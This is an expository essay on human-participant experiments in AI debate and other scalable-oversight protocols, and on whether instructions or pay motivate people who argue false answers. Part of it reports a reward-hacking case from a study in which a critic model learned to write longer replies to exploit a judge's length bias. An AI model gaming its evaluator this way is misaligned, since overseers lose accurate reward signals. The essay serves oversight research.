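# Instructed roles and real payoffs in human experiments on AI oversight

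## Why people play the parts of AI systems, and what they are told to want

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. Its researchers design oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures by which a less informed judge tries to get true answers from better informed experts. The experts are meant to be AI systems, but in many experiments they have been students, contractors or the researchers themselves, some of whom had to argue for an answer they knew to be false. The conclusions we can draw from such an experiment depend partly on how hard these people try, and therefore on the goals the researchers gave them.

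The need for protocols comes from the way developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards outputs they rate highly. This works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks. They can only grade harder ones, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. In still harder tasks, the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the grader to find. *Cognitive Science*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, gives the more everyday example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot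 separate true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a system to sound truthful whether or not it is.

### Debate, consultancy and decomposition

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the systems would learn it by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do. The proposal depends on a single claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

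Suppose two experts have read a sixty-page inspection report on a bridge, and a judge who has not read it must decide whether the inspector advised closing the bridge. One expert says no and quotes its statement that the deck can carry normal traffic. The other says yes and quotes the rest of the sentence, "once the northern bearings have been replaced". The judge now has to weigh one sentence instead of sixty pages. In an experiment, the expert with the correct answer is called the honest debater, and the expert whom the experimenters assigned the wrong answer is called the dishonest debater. The usual measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up favouring the correct answer.

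A few statements can settle a question whose full answer is enormous. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice announces how many primes lie below about a million, and how many of those fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in turn, and Bob again picks the bad part. After about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. In the idealised version, a judge who can make only quick checks (those that run in "polynomial time") can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. The proof assumes optimal play, so Bob always finds the bad half, whether or not a real person would be motivated to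 look for it.

Consultancy is the usual comparison condition. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. In the bridge case, the expert who says no would be a dishonest consultant. The judge would meet only that expert, would read that the deck can carry normal traffic, and would have nobody with a reason to supply the rest of the sentence. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a lone adviser actively tries to mislead the judge in half the sessions. This comparison may be too harsh. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) raises the objection that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, and that an "open" version, in which the consultant is not forced to argue for a false answer,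 is the cleaner baseline.

A decomposition study splits a task or an argument into small steps and gives each step to someone who sees nothing else. The research organisation Ought did much of the early work, calling it factored cognition. In Ought (2020), an experiment on film reviews, one expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and built a small tree of subclaims and quotations to support it. A second expert picked quotations that undermined the tree. Judges then rated the steps one at a time, and the claim stood only if every step did. In the bridge example, one judge would see the claim that the inspector advised closure, with two supporting statements and the rebuttals, and would say how likely the claim is if the statements hold. Another judge would see one of those statements and the quotations for and against it. Neither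 would see the report. An expert who builds the tree for a false claim has much the same job as a dishonest debater.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can hand up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of yourself. It stipulates that the copies are "just as capable and motivated as you are", but with hired participants, someone has to supply the motivation.

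### People as stand-ins

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made the fullest case for using people. Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, but Irving and Askell's worry was whether people are good enough judges for the truth to win. That question can be studied without machine learning, in a social science experiment where people play the debaters and another person judges. They compare this to the "Wizard of Oz" method in research on computer interfaces, where a hidden person does the work of a machine, except that here nobody conceals the substitution. They also wanted to find failures early, so that researchers would have time to try another protocol before anyone relied on one that fails with people.

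The protocols are meant for AI systems smarter than their judge, but the people who stand in for those systems as debaters come from the same population as the judge and are no smarter. Irving and colleagues had already suggested making up for this by giving the debaters more information than the judge, and most later work did so. The debaters see the picture, story or article, and the judge sees only what they choose to reveal.

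Michael and colleagues had another reason for using people in 2023, when chatbots could already argue to some extent. They wanted the strongest debaters they could get, as a proxy for future AI systems, so they recruited from a university debating team. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy, but they thought this might only mean that GPT-4 was not yet as good as a person at arguing and deceiving. This reason for using human debaters has weakened as models have improved. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did all the debating, and 507 people served only as judges.

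There is still a case for using human experts. AISI's list of research problems includes running oversight protocols with human participants when language models cannot yet carry them out. It asks for small trials that would improve the design of such experiments, and whether anyone can reproduce the benefit of cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question an earlier state of the opponent to catch shifts of meaning. People can only approximate this because a person's mind cannot be restored to an earlier state. AISI also wants a human test of prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol that so far exists mainly as theory. Pay is not on the list, though it would fit under experimental design.

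The agenda is a standing list of problems, not a call for bids. AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round of its grant programme and funded 60 projects in fields including cognitive science. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Why somebody has to lie well

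In debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, both AI systems may choose their answers, including the same one, and the hope is that training leads both to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In an experiment, two people free to choose might both tell the truth just because they are honest, and the experimenters would not learn whether lying is a winning strategy. They therefore assign one participant the false answer. The argument is that if the honest side wins against any liar, honesty is the best strategy and a system trained to play well would learn it.

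The word "any" makes the claim cover every way of lying, including ways nobody involved has thought of. An experiment can test only the lies its participants actually told, so a protocol has not really been tested if they lied half-heartedly.

For comparison, the one experiment that Irving and colleagues completed for the 2018 paper used a program as the liar, and it searched thoroughly for a lie that would win. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs argued for rival digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, it picked the honest program's digit in 88.9% of cases. The lying program ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. It also played out all nine possible false digits and was credited with a win if any of them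 worked. When the lying program no longer had to name its digit in advance, the honest program's share fell to 74.4%. It is debatable whether pixels have much to do with real disputes.

It is much harder to be sure that honesty wins when people debate. The OpenAI researchers also built a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is before a judge who sees only one pixel from each player. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell were wary of reading much into this. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because a person describing a real dog will list them easily and a person inventing a cat will stumble, though an AI system might not. The researchers also tried expert debates on theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson who had followed the whole debate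 picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. These trials were informal, and their results were mixed.

Irving and Askell ask whether, for a given task and judge, the *winning* debate strategy is honest. If debaters are picked at random, honesty might look unbeatable only because they haven't had the practice to learn to lie successfully. Irving and Askell suggest training debaters, letting them practise against each other and keeping the winners, though they admit that a better strategy might exist even then. They also worry that people may play badly "either out of inclination or ability". The worst case is people who play badly only when lying, because an honest win would then be misleading. A physicist, for example, may have spent a career trying to tell the truth and have no practice at building a coherent false account.

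Practice and selection mostly improve debaters' ability rather than their inclination to use it. A debater who could construct a devious argument but finds it distasteful, or doesn't think it's worth another hour with the source text, needs a reason to do it.

### Instruction, leaderboard, money

The simplest way to give participants a goal is to instruct them to pursue it. In an instructed role, experimenters tell the participant what to aim for, such as convincing the judge of answer B, and pay the same amount whatever the judge decides. A leaderboard incentive adds a public or private ranking by score, with no money attached. A real payoff is money or another valued reward that depends on how well the participant achieves the goal.

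Experiments mix instructions with real rewards, and the mix sometimes differs between roles in the same experiment. Michael and colleagues ranked honest debaters, dishonest debaters and judges on separate leaderboards and paid the judges by the hour regardless of score. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, described a more lopsided arrangement in answer to an audience question after a 2019 talk. One expert was told to be as accurate and honest as possible, while the other was told to trick the judge and was rewarded for succeeding. Asked whether the honest expert was rewarded too, Stuhlmüller said that was the way to do it in the long run, but for now Ought relied on participants "just doing the right thing". Readers of a study therefore need to know what each role stood to gain, and for doing what, as well as whether participants were paid.

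In the same talk, Stuhlmüller asked the audience to imagine experts who care only about their score, whether that score is money or a training signal, then conceded that people care about much else. Those other motives can hurt or help their performance. Someone offered a bonus may still lie badly because lying feels wrong, while a competitive student debater may argue hard for a false answer with only pride at stake.

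An AI debater in training is in a different position. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If the solver won a share *r* of those votes, its reward was *r* and the critic's was 1 − *r*, apart from penalties for format and length. Training then adjusted the model towards whatever had won. In early runs with no word limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it was winning on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Nobody had told the critic to look for this bias. Kenton and colleagues had to impose limits of up to 150 words on its critiques to restore the balance.

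A person told to win might never find such a trick, or might notice it and think it beneath them. Instructions can also fall short with AI models. Carro and colleagues used prompts to assign sides to their AI debaters, and required each to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreement.

Most human experiments on oversight use an instruction in place of a training process that selects for winning. Whether that substitution is fair depends on facts about people that other fields had already studied. Psychologists have compared lies told on request with lies told for gain. Experimental economists have studied for decades when a payment gives participants the motive the experimenter intended. They ask that the reward depend on the participant's actions in a way the participant understands (salience) and that it outweigh the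 participant's other motives and the effort required (dominance), and an hourly wage that stays the same whoever wins the debate meets neither condition.

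## When a payment gives a participant the motive the experimenter wants

Salience and dominance come from induced-value theory, developed by the economist Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for making laboratory experiments a tool of the discipline. Smith worked out the main ideas in seminars at Purdue University in the mid-1960s and published them in *Experimental economics* (1976). Economists wanted to test theories about buyers and sellers with particular preferences, but the students in their experiments had their own preferences, which the experimenters could neither see nor control. Smith proposed using money to give them the preferences a theory required.

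### Turning a stranger into a buyer

Suppose an experimenter asks a student to buy tokens in a small market. The tokens are worthless in themselves, but the experimenter promises to redeem them afterwards, at $10 for the first, $7 for the second and $4 for the third. If tokens sell at $6, the student gains $4 on the first and $1 on the second, and would lose $2 on the third, so she should buy two. At $8 she should buy one, and at $3 all three. The experimenter can work out her demand at every price knowing only that she prefers more money to less.

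Beyond that, how she feels about money doesn't matter. Let *R(q)* be the total redemption value of *q* tokens, *p* the price per token, and *U* the unknown utility she gets from money. She wants to maximize *U(R(q) − pq)*. As long as *U* always rises with money, it is largest where *R(q) − pq* is largest, so her best choice of *q* doesn't depend on the exact form of *U*. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the general version, in which a buyer keeps buying until the redemption value of one more unit equals the price.

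Payments to a seller work in reverse. The experimenter might charge the seller $3 for the first token, $5 for the second and $9 for the third, and let the seller keep whatever the buyer pays above that. The buyer and seller can earn at most $9 between them, by trading two tokens. If they trade only one, they earn at most $7, and the experimenter can report that the market captured 78% of the possible gains. Cox and Sadiraj write in *Incentives*, a handbook chapter, that groups of participants come close to 100% within a few repetitions of a double auction, where buyers and sellers call out prices and anyone may accept. Calculating these percentages requires knowing what each token was worth to each person.

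Smith thought there was nothing artificial about this. A share certificate is also a piece of paper that has value because of the claim attached to it. Without the promise of redemption, a participant would have no more reason to buy tokens than an investor would have to buy Chrysler stock that carried no claim on Chrysler. A false answer about a bridge likewise has little value of its own, because hardly anyone cares whether a stranger believes it, so the experimenter has to attach a value to it.

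### Five conditions

Smith's fullest account of the conditions under which a payment gives a participant the intended motive is in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), list five of them: nonsatiation, salience, dominance, privacy and parallelism. According to Cox and Sadiraj, Smith credited salience, dominance and privacy to another economist, Louis Wilde.

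Nonsatiation means that participants always want more of the reward. Given two options that take no effort to choose between and differ only in what they pay, they take the one that pays more. Cash nearly always meets this condition, but points may not. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026) quotes a passage on this from Smith's 1976 paper. Smith accepted that telling people to imagine they are making a profit often works in simple tasks, but warned that they may soon have had enough of profits in points. A buyer who has had enough stops looking for a cheaper seller, and the experimenter no longer knows the buyer's demand.

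A fee for turning up is not salient. If our buyer received $15 whatever she did, she might pay $12 for her first token just to be finished, and we would learn nothing about a market in which someone values that token at $10. Salience also requires participants to understand how they earn the reward. Gneezy describes a 2022 experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson on a payment formula meant to make it profitable for participants to report their true beliefs. When the experimenters explained the incentives in detail, error rates rose above 40%, and only 15% of participants reported truthfully throughout. Bigger payments may not correct such misunderstandings because, as Cox and Sadiraj note, people can be sure they understood the game and be wrong.

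A dominant reward has to outweigh the effort of earning it. Smith wrote a participant's utility as *U(M, E)*, where *M* is the money and *E* the effort, and in two of his double auctions he paid a commission of five cents per trade on top of the profit, so that a trade worth a penny or two would still seem worth making. Zeballos and coauthors (2019), in a white paper on payments to participants, mention other influences a reward has to outweigh, such as the wish to please the experimenter, enjoyment of the task and boredom. Experimenters want to see the choice a participant would make if thinking took no effort, but participants take that effort into account, and the experimenter can't observe it. Smith conceded that an experimenter therefore controls only the gross value of an action and never quite knows the net value.

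Privacy means that participants know only their own payoffs. When they can see other people's, they start comparing them with their own. Cox and Sadiraj recount experiments from the early 1960s by Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel, in which pairs of participants played rival firms. With full information, some players maximised their own profit, some tried to beat the other player and some tried to maximise the joint total. Comparison can also distort market experiments. If every buyer has the same value, every seller has the same cost and there are more units on one side, theory predicts that the scarcer side will take all the gains. Laboratory markets reach this result when values and costs are private, but have more trouble reaching it when they are public, apparently because people object to the split. Healy adds that privacy removes the desire to come first.

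Parallelism is the claim that what happens in the laboratory also happens outside it under similar conditions. An experiment can meet every other condition and still fail this one. Smith put the burden of proof on critics, whose complaint he considered speculation unless they had field data showing a difference. Healy takes a weaker view, that experiments supply provocative examples that deserve consideration in the field, without any guarantee. Critics cannot produce the data Smith asked for when the "field" is an AI system that nobody has built yet, so Healy's view seems safer.

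### When a mistake costs pennies

A reward can be salient and still be too small to matter. *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (Harrison, 1989) raised this objection to a series of sealed-bid auction experiments in which the highest bidder won and paid their bid. Participants kept bidding more than a standard model predicted for risk-neutral bidders, and researchers had counted this against the model. Harrison asked how much money the participants had lost by bidding above the prediction.

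Suppose two bidders each privately value the prize at between $0 and $10, with all amounts equally likely. The model predicts that each will bid half of that value. If one does, a bid of *b* dollars (up to $5) from the other wins with probability *b*/5. A bidder who values the prize at $8 therefore expects to earn (8 − *b*) × *b*/5. The best bid is $4, which earns $3.20 on average. A bid of $4.50 looks like a clear departure from the theory, but it still earns $3.15 on average, and few people would think hard about a difference of five cents.

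Harrison concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models. In a later article on choice under uncertainty, Harrison called the same problem a failure of dominance and admitted that it never fully disappears, because some choice is always so close to the best one that the difference isn't worth anyone's attention.

In a comment on *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Cox, Smith and Walker, whose auctions Harrison had criticised, disputed the premise that money is a more natural measure of bidding behaviour than the bids themselves. Smith and Walker also tested whether people overbid because it cost them so little. In *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions* (1993), they multiplied the usual payoffs by 5, 10 and 20, so that a participant could earn up to $250, and ran other auctions with no payoff. With higher payoffs, people still overbid,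 if anything slightly more, though the increase was not statistically significant. Their bids did become much less scattered.

Smith and Walker favoured an explanation based on decision cost. People stop thinking when the extra effort would outweigh the expected gain. In a simple version of the idea, a participant who puts in effort *e* expects to lose *L(e)* through mistakes and bears a decision cost *C(e)*. If the experimenter multiplies all payoffs by *k*, the participant chooses *e* to minimise *kL(e) + C(e)*. A larger *k* makes more effort worthwhile and mistakes rarer, but it doesn't change what the person is trying to do. This fits the auctions, where higher stakes reduced the scatter but didn't change the overbidding. It also fits Smith and Walker's survey of 31 studies, *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics* (1993), in which rewards reduced the variance of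 the results in virtually all cases and, in several, also moved the typical choice towards the predictions of rational models.

So Harrison was right that people are careless when carelessness is cheap, but this did not explain the overbidding.

How steep the rewards need to be depends on the task. In *Payoff Dominance vs. Cognitive Transparency in Decision Making*, McClelland and colleagues studied a purchase decision and found that people needed steep payoffs when they had to search for the best strategy, but shallow payoffs were enough when they could deduce it from the information they had. A dishonest debater usually has to search for the half-sentence in the inspection report that will mislead this particular judge, whereas her honest opponent can often just quote the recommendation. A small bonus might therefore be enough for the honest debater but too little for the dishonest one.

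Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, argues more generally that every experiment tests a theory together with some side assumptions, including that the payoffs were adequate. Harrison questioned that assumption to defend a theory against unfavorable results. In research on debate, questioning it is more likely to cast doubt on the results researchers hoped for, because honest debaters may have won only because the payoffs didn't make lying well worth the effort.

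### Economists who insist on pay and psychologists who don't

Most experimental economists treat payment for performance as compulsory. Coursey's encyclopedia entry on *Experimental Economics* says that economic experiments are not role-playing exercises. Gneezy cites a 1993 textbook by Davis and Holt that calls the lack of salient financial rewards a "fatal error", and reports that the field's flagship journal considers only experiments with incentives. Croson (2005), in *The Method of Experimental Economics*, explains that economic theories predict what people do when they face real, salient rewards, so data from experiments without such rewards are irrelevant to those predictions.

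Psychologists have been more relaxed than economists about paying participants for performance. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001) compared the two traditions in *Experimental practices in economics* and argued that psychologists should pay for performance more often. According to Gneezy's summary, they drew on 186 studies of decision making published between 1988 and 1997. Only ten of these had systematically compared payment with no payment, and five of the ten found no significant main effect on performance. Hertwig and Ortmann concluded that payment often moves decisions closer to the rational standard and can make the data much less variable. Ten studies seem too few to support a general rule for or against payment.

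Some of the replies were critical. *Financial incentives do not pave the road to good experimentation* (2001) argues that pay can distort people's understanding of a task and make them worse at it. Anton Kühberger, whom Gneezy quotes, thought that decision making was "hypothetical to its very core", and that running every study both with and without pay was a waste of money when nobody had a theory of which features would make a difference. In *Monetary incentives, what are they good for?*, Read (2005) tried to explain how payment works when it does. It can make people think harder, direct their motivation towards a goal or stir up an emotion. Read pointed out that money doesn't guarantee these effects and that experimenters can often get them without it, and saw no basis for requiring payment. Hertwig and Ortmann answered that Read had misrepresented them and picked the evidence selectively,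 and asked again for more data on what incentives do.

Gneezy, an experimental economist, has now adopted much of the psychologists' case. People come into the laboratory with their own motives, and payment may weaken those motives instead of adding to them. Gneezy would keep payment as the standard but wants journals to accept good reasons for departing from it. Among colleagues who commented on the article, Dan Friedman objected to any suggestion that experimental economists believe people care only about money, and James Cox argued that a theory which fails in a laboratory with induced values has failed, whatever people do elsewhere. Economists can also point to the replication rate of their experiments, which Gneezy gives as 61%, against 36% in psychology. Gneezy thinks stricter procedures are probably the reason, but payment is only one of those procedures, so the figures don't show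 how much it contributed.

Gneezy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that payment is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, so hypothetical rewards may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know the direction. This rule is risky for much unpaid debate research, where the main question is whether the honest side tends to win, because an extra hour of work by the liar can change who wins. Croson's argument also applies to debate with little alteration, since the theory behind debate concerns debaters who are trying to win, just as Croson's theories concern people who face real rewards.

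### Four ways to reward a liar

Suppose a participant called Ruth has to persuade a judge that the inspector did not advise closing the bridge. She has read the report and knows that the inspector did. The table shows how well four schemes meet the conditions.

| What Ruth gets | Nonsatiation | Salience | Dominance | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to win, and nothing else | No reward to want more of | No | No | Yes, as there are no payoffs to compare |
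| $20 an hour | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A place on a public leaderboard | Doubtful | Yes, if she understands the scoring | Depends on how competitive she is | No |
| $6 for each debate she wins | Yes | Yes, if she knows how the judge decides | Depends on the amount | Yes, if nobody announces earnings |

The hourly wage may get Ruth to turn up, but if she can choose how long to take, she earns more by working slowly.

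A leaderboard deliberately breaks the privacy condition. Smith wanted to keep the desire to come first out of his markets, while here the experimenter relies on it. For a competitive person, that desire may be stronger than any bonus the researchers could afford, but its strength varies with her rank. If Ruth is fourteenth out of twenty with two debates left, the chance of another win may not motivate her at all, and if she is comfortably first, she may no longer care about winning more. The researchers also have to rank liars against other liars, or she will start at a disadvantage.

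Even a bonus of the kind economists favor can fail as the payments in Harrison's auctions did, because extra effort may add too little to expected earnings. Suppose Ruth has a 30% chance of winning with the case she has already prepared, and another hour with the report would raise this to 35%. At $6 a win, that hour is worth 30 cents to her. If she values her free time at $15 an hour, the bonus would have to be $300 to make the extra work worthwhile. Few research budgets could cover that, and it would be cheaper to pay her by the hour to prepare as well. The wage would make up for her lost free time, so the bonus would only have to overcome boredom and any distaste she has for lying. The wage alone would not be enough, because it gives her no financial reason to win.

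The table omits parallelism because no scheme can guarantee it. But the bonus has the same form as an AI debater's reward in training, since both depend on the verdict.

### Whether an instruction can be enough

Ruth might try hard in her role even without a bonus. People play hard at board games for no money, and a volunteer who agrees to argue for the wrong answer may come to want the judge to believe it. Smith allowed for this, noting that participants can attach a "game value" to make-believe profits. This does no harm as long as they enjoy a larger make-believe profit more than a smaller one, because the game then motivates them in the same direction as money would. An instruction alone could therefore induce value if Ruth cares about each additional win and cares enough to do the work.

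Smith did not want to rely on it, because he expected role-playing to give results that varied more with the experimenter, the group of participants and the complexity of the task. Gneezy thinks that Smith underrated motives of this kind, which can be strong when a task is engaging or tied to a person's sense of competence. Debating is much more likely to motivate members of a university debating team in this way than trading tokens is to motivate students, so the defence has some force for the debaters, but less for a contractor on the twentieth article of the week.

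Even a willing participant has to interpret the instruction. "Play the dishonest expert" and "get the judge to choose the wrong answer" are different goals. Ruth can make a respectable false argument and then stop, feeling that she has played the dishonest expert as asked. If she suspects that the researchers hope the truth will win, her wish to be helpful may even work against her assigned goal. A bonus for each win removes the ambiguity, which may help even when the sum is trivial. This is what Read meant by directing motivation, though, and Read would say that a clearer instruction could do the same without a payment.

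The difference between the two debaters' instructions is a harder problem for the defence. The honest debater is told to do what most people would do anyway, while Ruth, the dishonest debater, first has to put aside a habit of telling the truth. Even if both accept their goals equally willingly, she may end up less motivated, in which case the results will make the protocol look better than it is.

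When a participant is only instructed to pursue a goal, the experimenter can't see how far she has adopted it. With the token buyer, the experimenter knew the gross value of each purchase but not the effort it took her. With an instruction, the experimenter knows neither the value nor the effort, but can find out how far participants have adopted the goal by comparing liars who get a bonus with liars who don't. The work on decision cost gives a rough answer to Kühberger's complaint that nobody could say in advance when such a comparison would matter. It should matter most when participants have to search for a good strategy and have little reason of their own to keep looking, as many dishonest debaters do.

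## What payment changes in choices, effort and performance

Economists and psychologists have compared paid and unpaid participants for decades, but rarely in experiments that involve lying. Payment can change which option people choose, such as a safe lottery over a risky one. It can also change how hard they work at a task and how well they do it. Ruth's role as the dishonest debater involves both a task and a choice, because she has to search the report for a passage that will mislead the judge and then decide whether she is willing to use it.

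### Choices that are only imagined

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based much of their work on choices between imaginary gambles. In 1979 they defended this method by assuming that people often know how they would act if a choice were real, and have no particular reason to hide it. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) tested that assumption with large amounts of real money and found evidence against it.

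Holt and Laury gave participants a list of ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both lotteries had a 10% chance of paying their higher prize. That chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the tenth. A person who cared only about average winnings would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch. Anyone who chose it more often was averse to risk, and the number of safe choices measured how averse. Some groups then saw the same list with every prize multiplied by 20 in imaginary money, some in real money and some in both. In a few very expensive sessions, the prizes were multiplied by 50 or 90. At 90 times the original prizes, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9.

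With imaginary money, the size of the prizes hardly affected people's choices. They made an average of 4.9 safe choices when the prizes were 20 times the usual size and 5.3 when they were 90 times, about as many as when they played for a few real dollars. With real money, the averages were 6.0 and 7.2. Of the 93 people who played for the 20-fold prizes with both imaginary and real money, 44 were more cautious with real money and only 7 were less so. Six of the 18 people who played for the largest real prizes chose the safe lottery nine times and switched only when the riskier one was certain to pay $346.50.

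Harrison and colleagues (2005) objected that nearly everyone had already worked through the list for small prizes, which could have influenced their later answers. Holt and Laury (2005) accepted the objection and ran a new experiment in which each person saw the list under only one payment condition. People were still more averse to risk when the real prizes were larger. A researcher who had used only imaginary money would have concluded that the size of the prizes makes no difference.

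Purchases show a similar gap, called hypothetical bias, between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. In a 1999 review of payment in experiments, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth describe a study in which 31% of participants said they would buy a product, such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought it when they had the chance. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods. They had expected this, because an imaginary purchase doesn't strain anyone's budget and because people struggle to judge what an unfamiliar product is worth to them.

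The size of the bias varies too much for researchers to correct an unpaid result by dividing it by a standard number. In the surveys that Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed, the ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay ran from 0.7 to 11.8. The mean was 3.2, but pooling the studies statistically gave 1.79. Researchers had often run the real and hypothetical surveys differently, which may account for some of the spread.

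Instructions alone can remove some of the bias. Researchers often read respondents a "cheap talk" script, warning them that people tend to overstate what they would pay. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), a meta-analysis of 67 studies, reports that such scripts lower stated values by about 20% on average. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and also found that the scripts helped, as did persuading respondents that their answers would have consequences and asking them afterwards how certain they were. This gives some support to Read's view that instructions can partly replace payment. But a cheap talk script warns people about a known error. An oversight researcher doesn't know how far an unpaid debater falls short of a paid one, or in what way, so can't give an equally specific warning.

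Payment makes much less difference when people choose between some money now and more money later. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2022) compared real payment for such choices with a one-in-ten chance of payment and with no payment. The 2,038 participants came from a laboratory in Spain, a field experiment in Nigeria and an online experiment in the UK. On four measures of patience, the results ruled out an average shift from hypothetical payment of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Many earlier comparisons also found no difference, but they had 60 participants or fewer.

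In a 2020 draft based on a smaller sample, Brañas-Garza and colleagues concluded that paying one participant in ten was a poor substitute for paying everyone, but they dropped this conclusion from the published article. They also warned against extending their result to risk or generosity. For risk, they cited two experiments, one of them their own, in which people took more risks when only some participants would receive their winnings.

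Hypothetical choices probably differ from real ones when people fail to imagine some part of the real situation. Someone imagining a gamble doesn't feel the disappointment of going home with $9 instead of $144, and someone imagining a purchase doesn't part with the money. By contrast, deciding whether to wait for a larger sum is more familiar, and neither choice makes a person look much better than the other.

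Payment can change people's choices without making them think harder. In the dictator game, one participant decides how to split a sum of money with another, and people usually keep substantially more when the money is real. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that participants have other goals, such as appearing generous or pleasing the experimenter, and that real money partly displaces them. Avoiding boredom is another such goal. When people bet hundreds of times on which of two lights will come on, and the red one comes on 60% of the time, the most profitable strategy is to bet on red every time. Most people vary their bets instead, perhaps for entertainment, but they bet on red more often when the payoffs rise.

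Ruth really does have to persuade someone, so her task is more real than a hypothetical purchase. If she is unpaid, though, she can decide that quoting half a sentence is too underhand and lose the debate without losing any money, much as a player in an unpaid dictator game can give away imaginary money. If a win earns her $6, refusing to use the quotation could lose her that money. An experimenter who sees unpaid debaters avoid a trick therefore can't infer that someone with a stake in winning would avoid it too.

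### When effort improves the result

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied the size of payments. Most often, payment made no difference to average performance. To explain when it did, they adapted the production function, which economists use to describe how capital and labour combine to make goods. In their version, participants combine existing knowledge, or "cognitive capital", with mental effort, and the task determines how much each contributes to a good answer.

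Effort can sometimes replace knowledge. To find the cheapest route across a network of towns, for example, you can add up the cost of every possible route, which takes a lot of effort, or use a mathematical shortcut that works backwards from the destination, if you know it. A bonus might persuade you to add up every route, but it won't give you knowledge of the shortcut.

People's pupils widen slightly when they concentrate, so researchers can measure them to check whether money makes people try harder. In one memory experiment, participants' pupils widened more when they could earn 5 cents than when they could earn 1 cent, and they got 55% of the nouns right instead of 18%. In another experiment, participants heard four digits and repeated them after adding 0 or 1 to each. Higher pay again widened their pupils, but they already got 88% right at low pay, so extra effort could not improve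 their score much. Trying harder also doesn't help when a task is too hard. Playing for real money did not improve people's bids in an exercise about buying a company, because hardly anyone could work out the best bid.

Extra effort can also reduce accuracy. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked participants to predict which of 20 students had won honours, based on their grades. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who could earn 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right.

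Camerer and Hogarth summarise other reviews that found a similar pattern. Bonner, Young and Hastie found that payment often helped with tasks that needed little skill, such as spotting typing errors, but had essentially no positive effect on problem solving. Jenkins and colleagues found that payment increased output in most of the 41 studies of how much people produced, but had quite weak effects in the six studies of how well people did the work. By analogy, a bonus might lead Ruth to write longer speeches with more quotations without making them more convincing.

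Practice or a familiar setting can help about as much as higher pay. In Smith and Walker's auctions, one session of experience moved bids toward the theoretical prediction about as much as a tenfold increase in pay did. In another study, putting a probability problem in accounting terms instead of abstract ones improved accounting students' performance about as much as higher pay did.

Camerer and Hogarth also found that introducing a small payment changed behaviour more often than raising a modest one to a large one. Like Smith and Walker, they often saw less scatter with higher pay. In one study, committees of five had to agree on a point on a plane, and members earned more the closer the chosen point was to their own assigned point. Raising the rate from a few cents to a few dollars hardly moved the average choice but greatly reduced the scatter around it. In debate, higher pay could similarly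 lead to fewer half-hearted performances, even if it didn't make the best liars any better.

### A model of Ruth's effort

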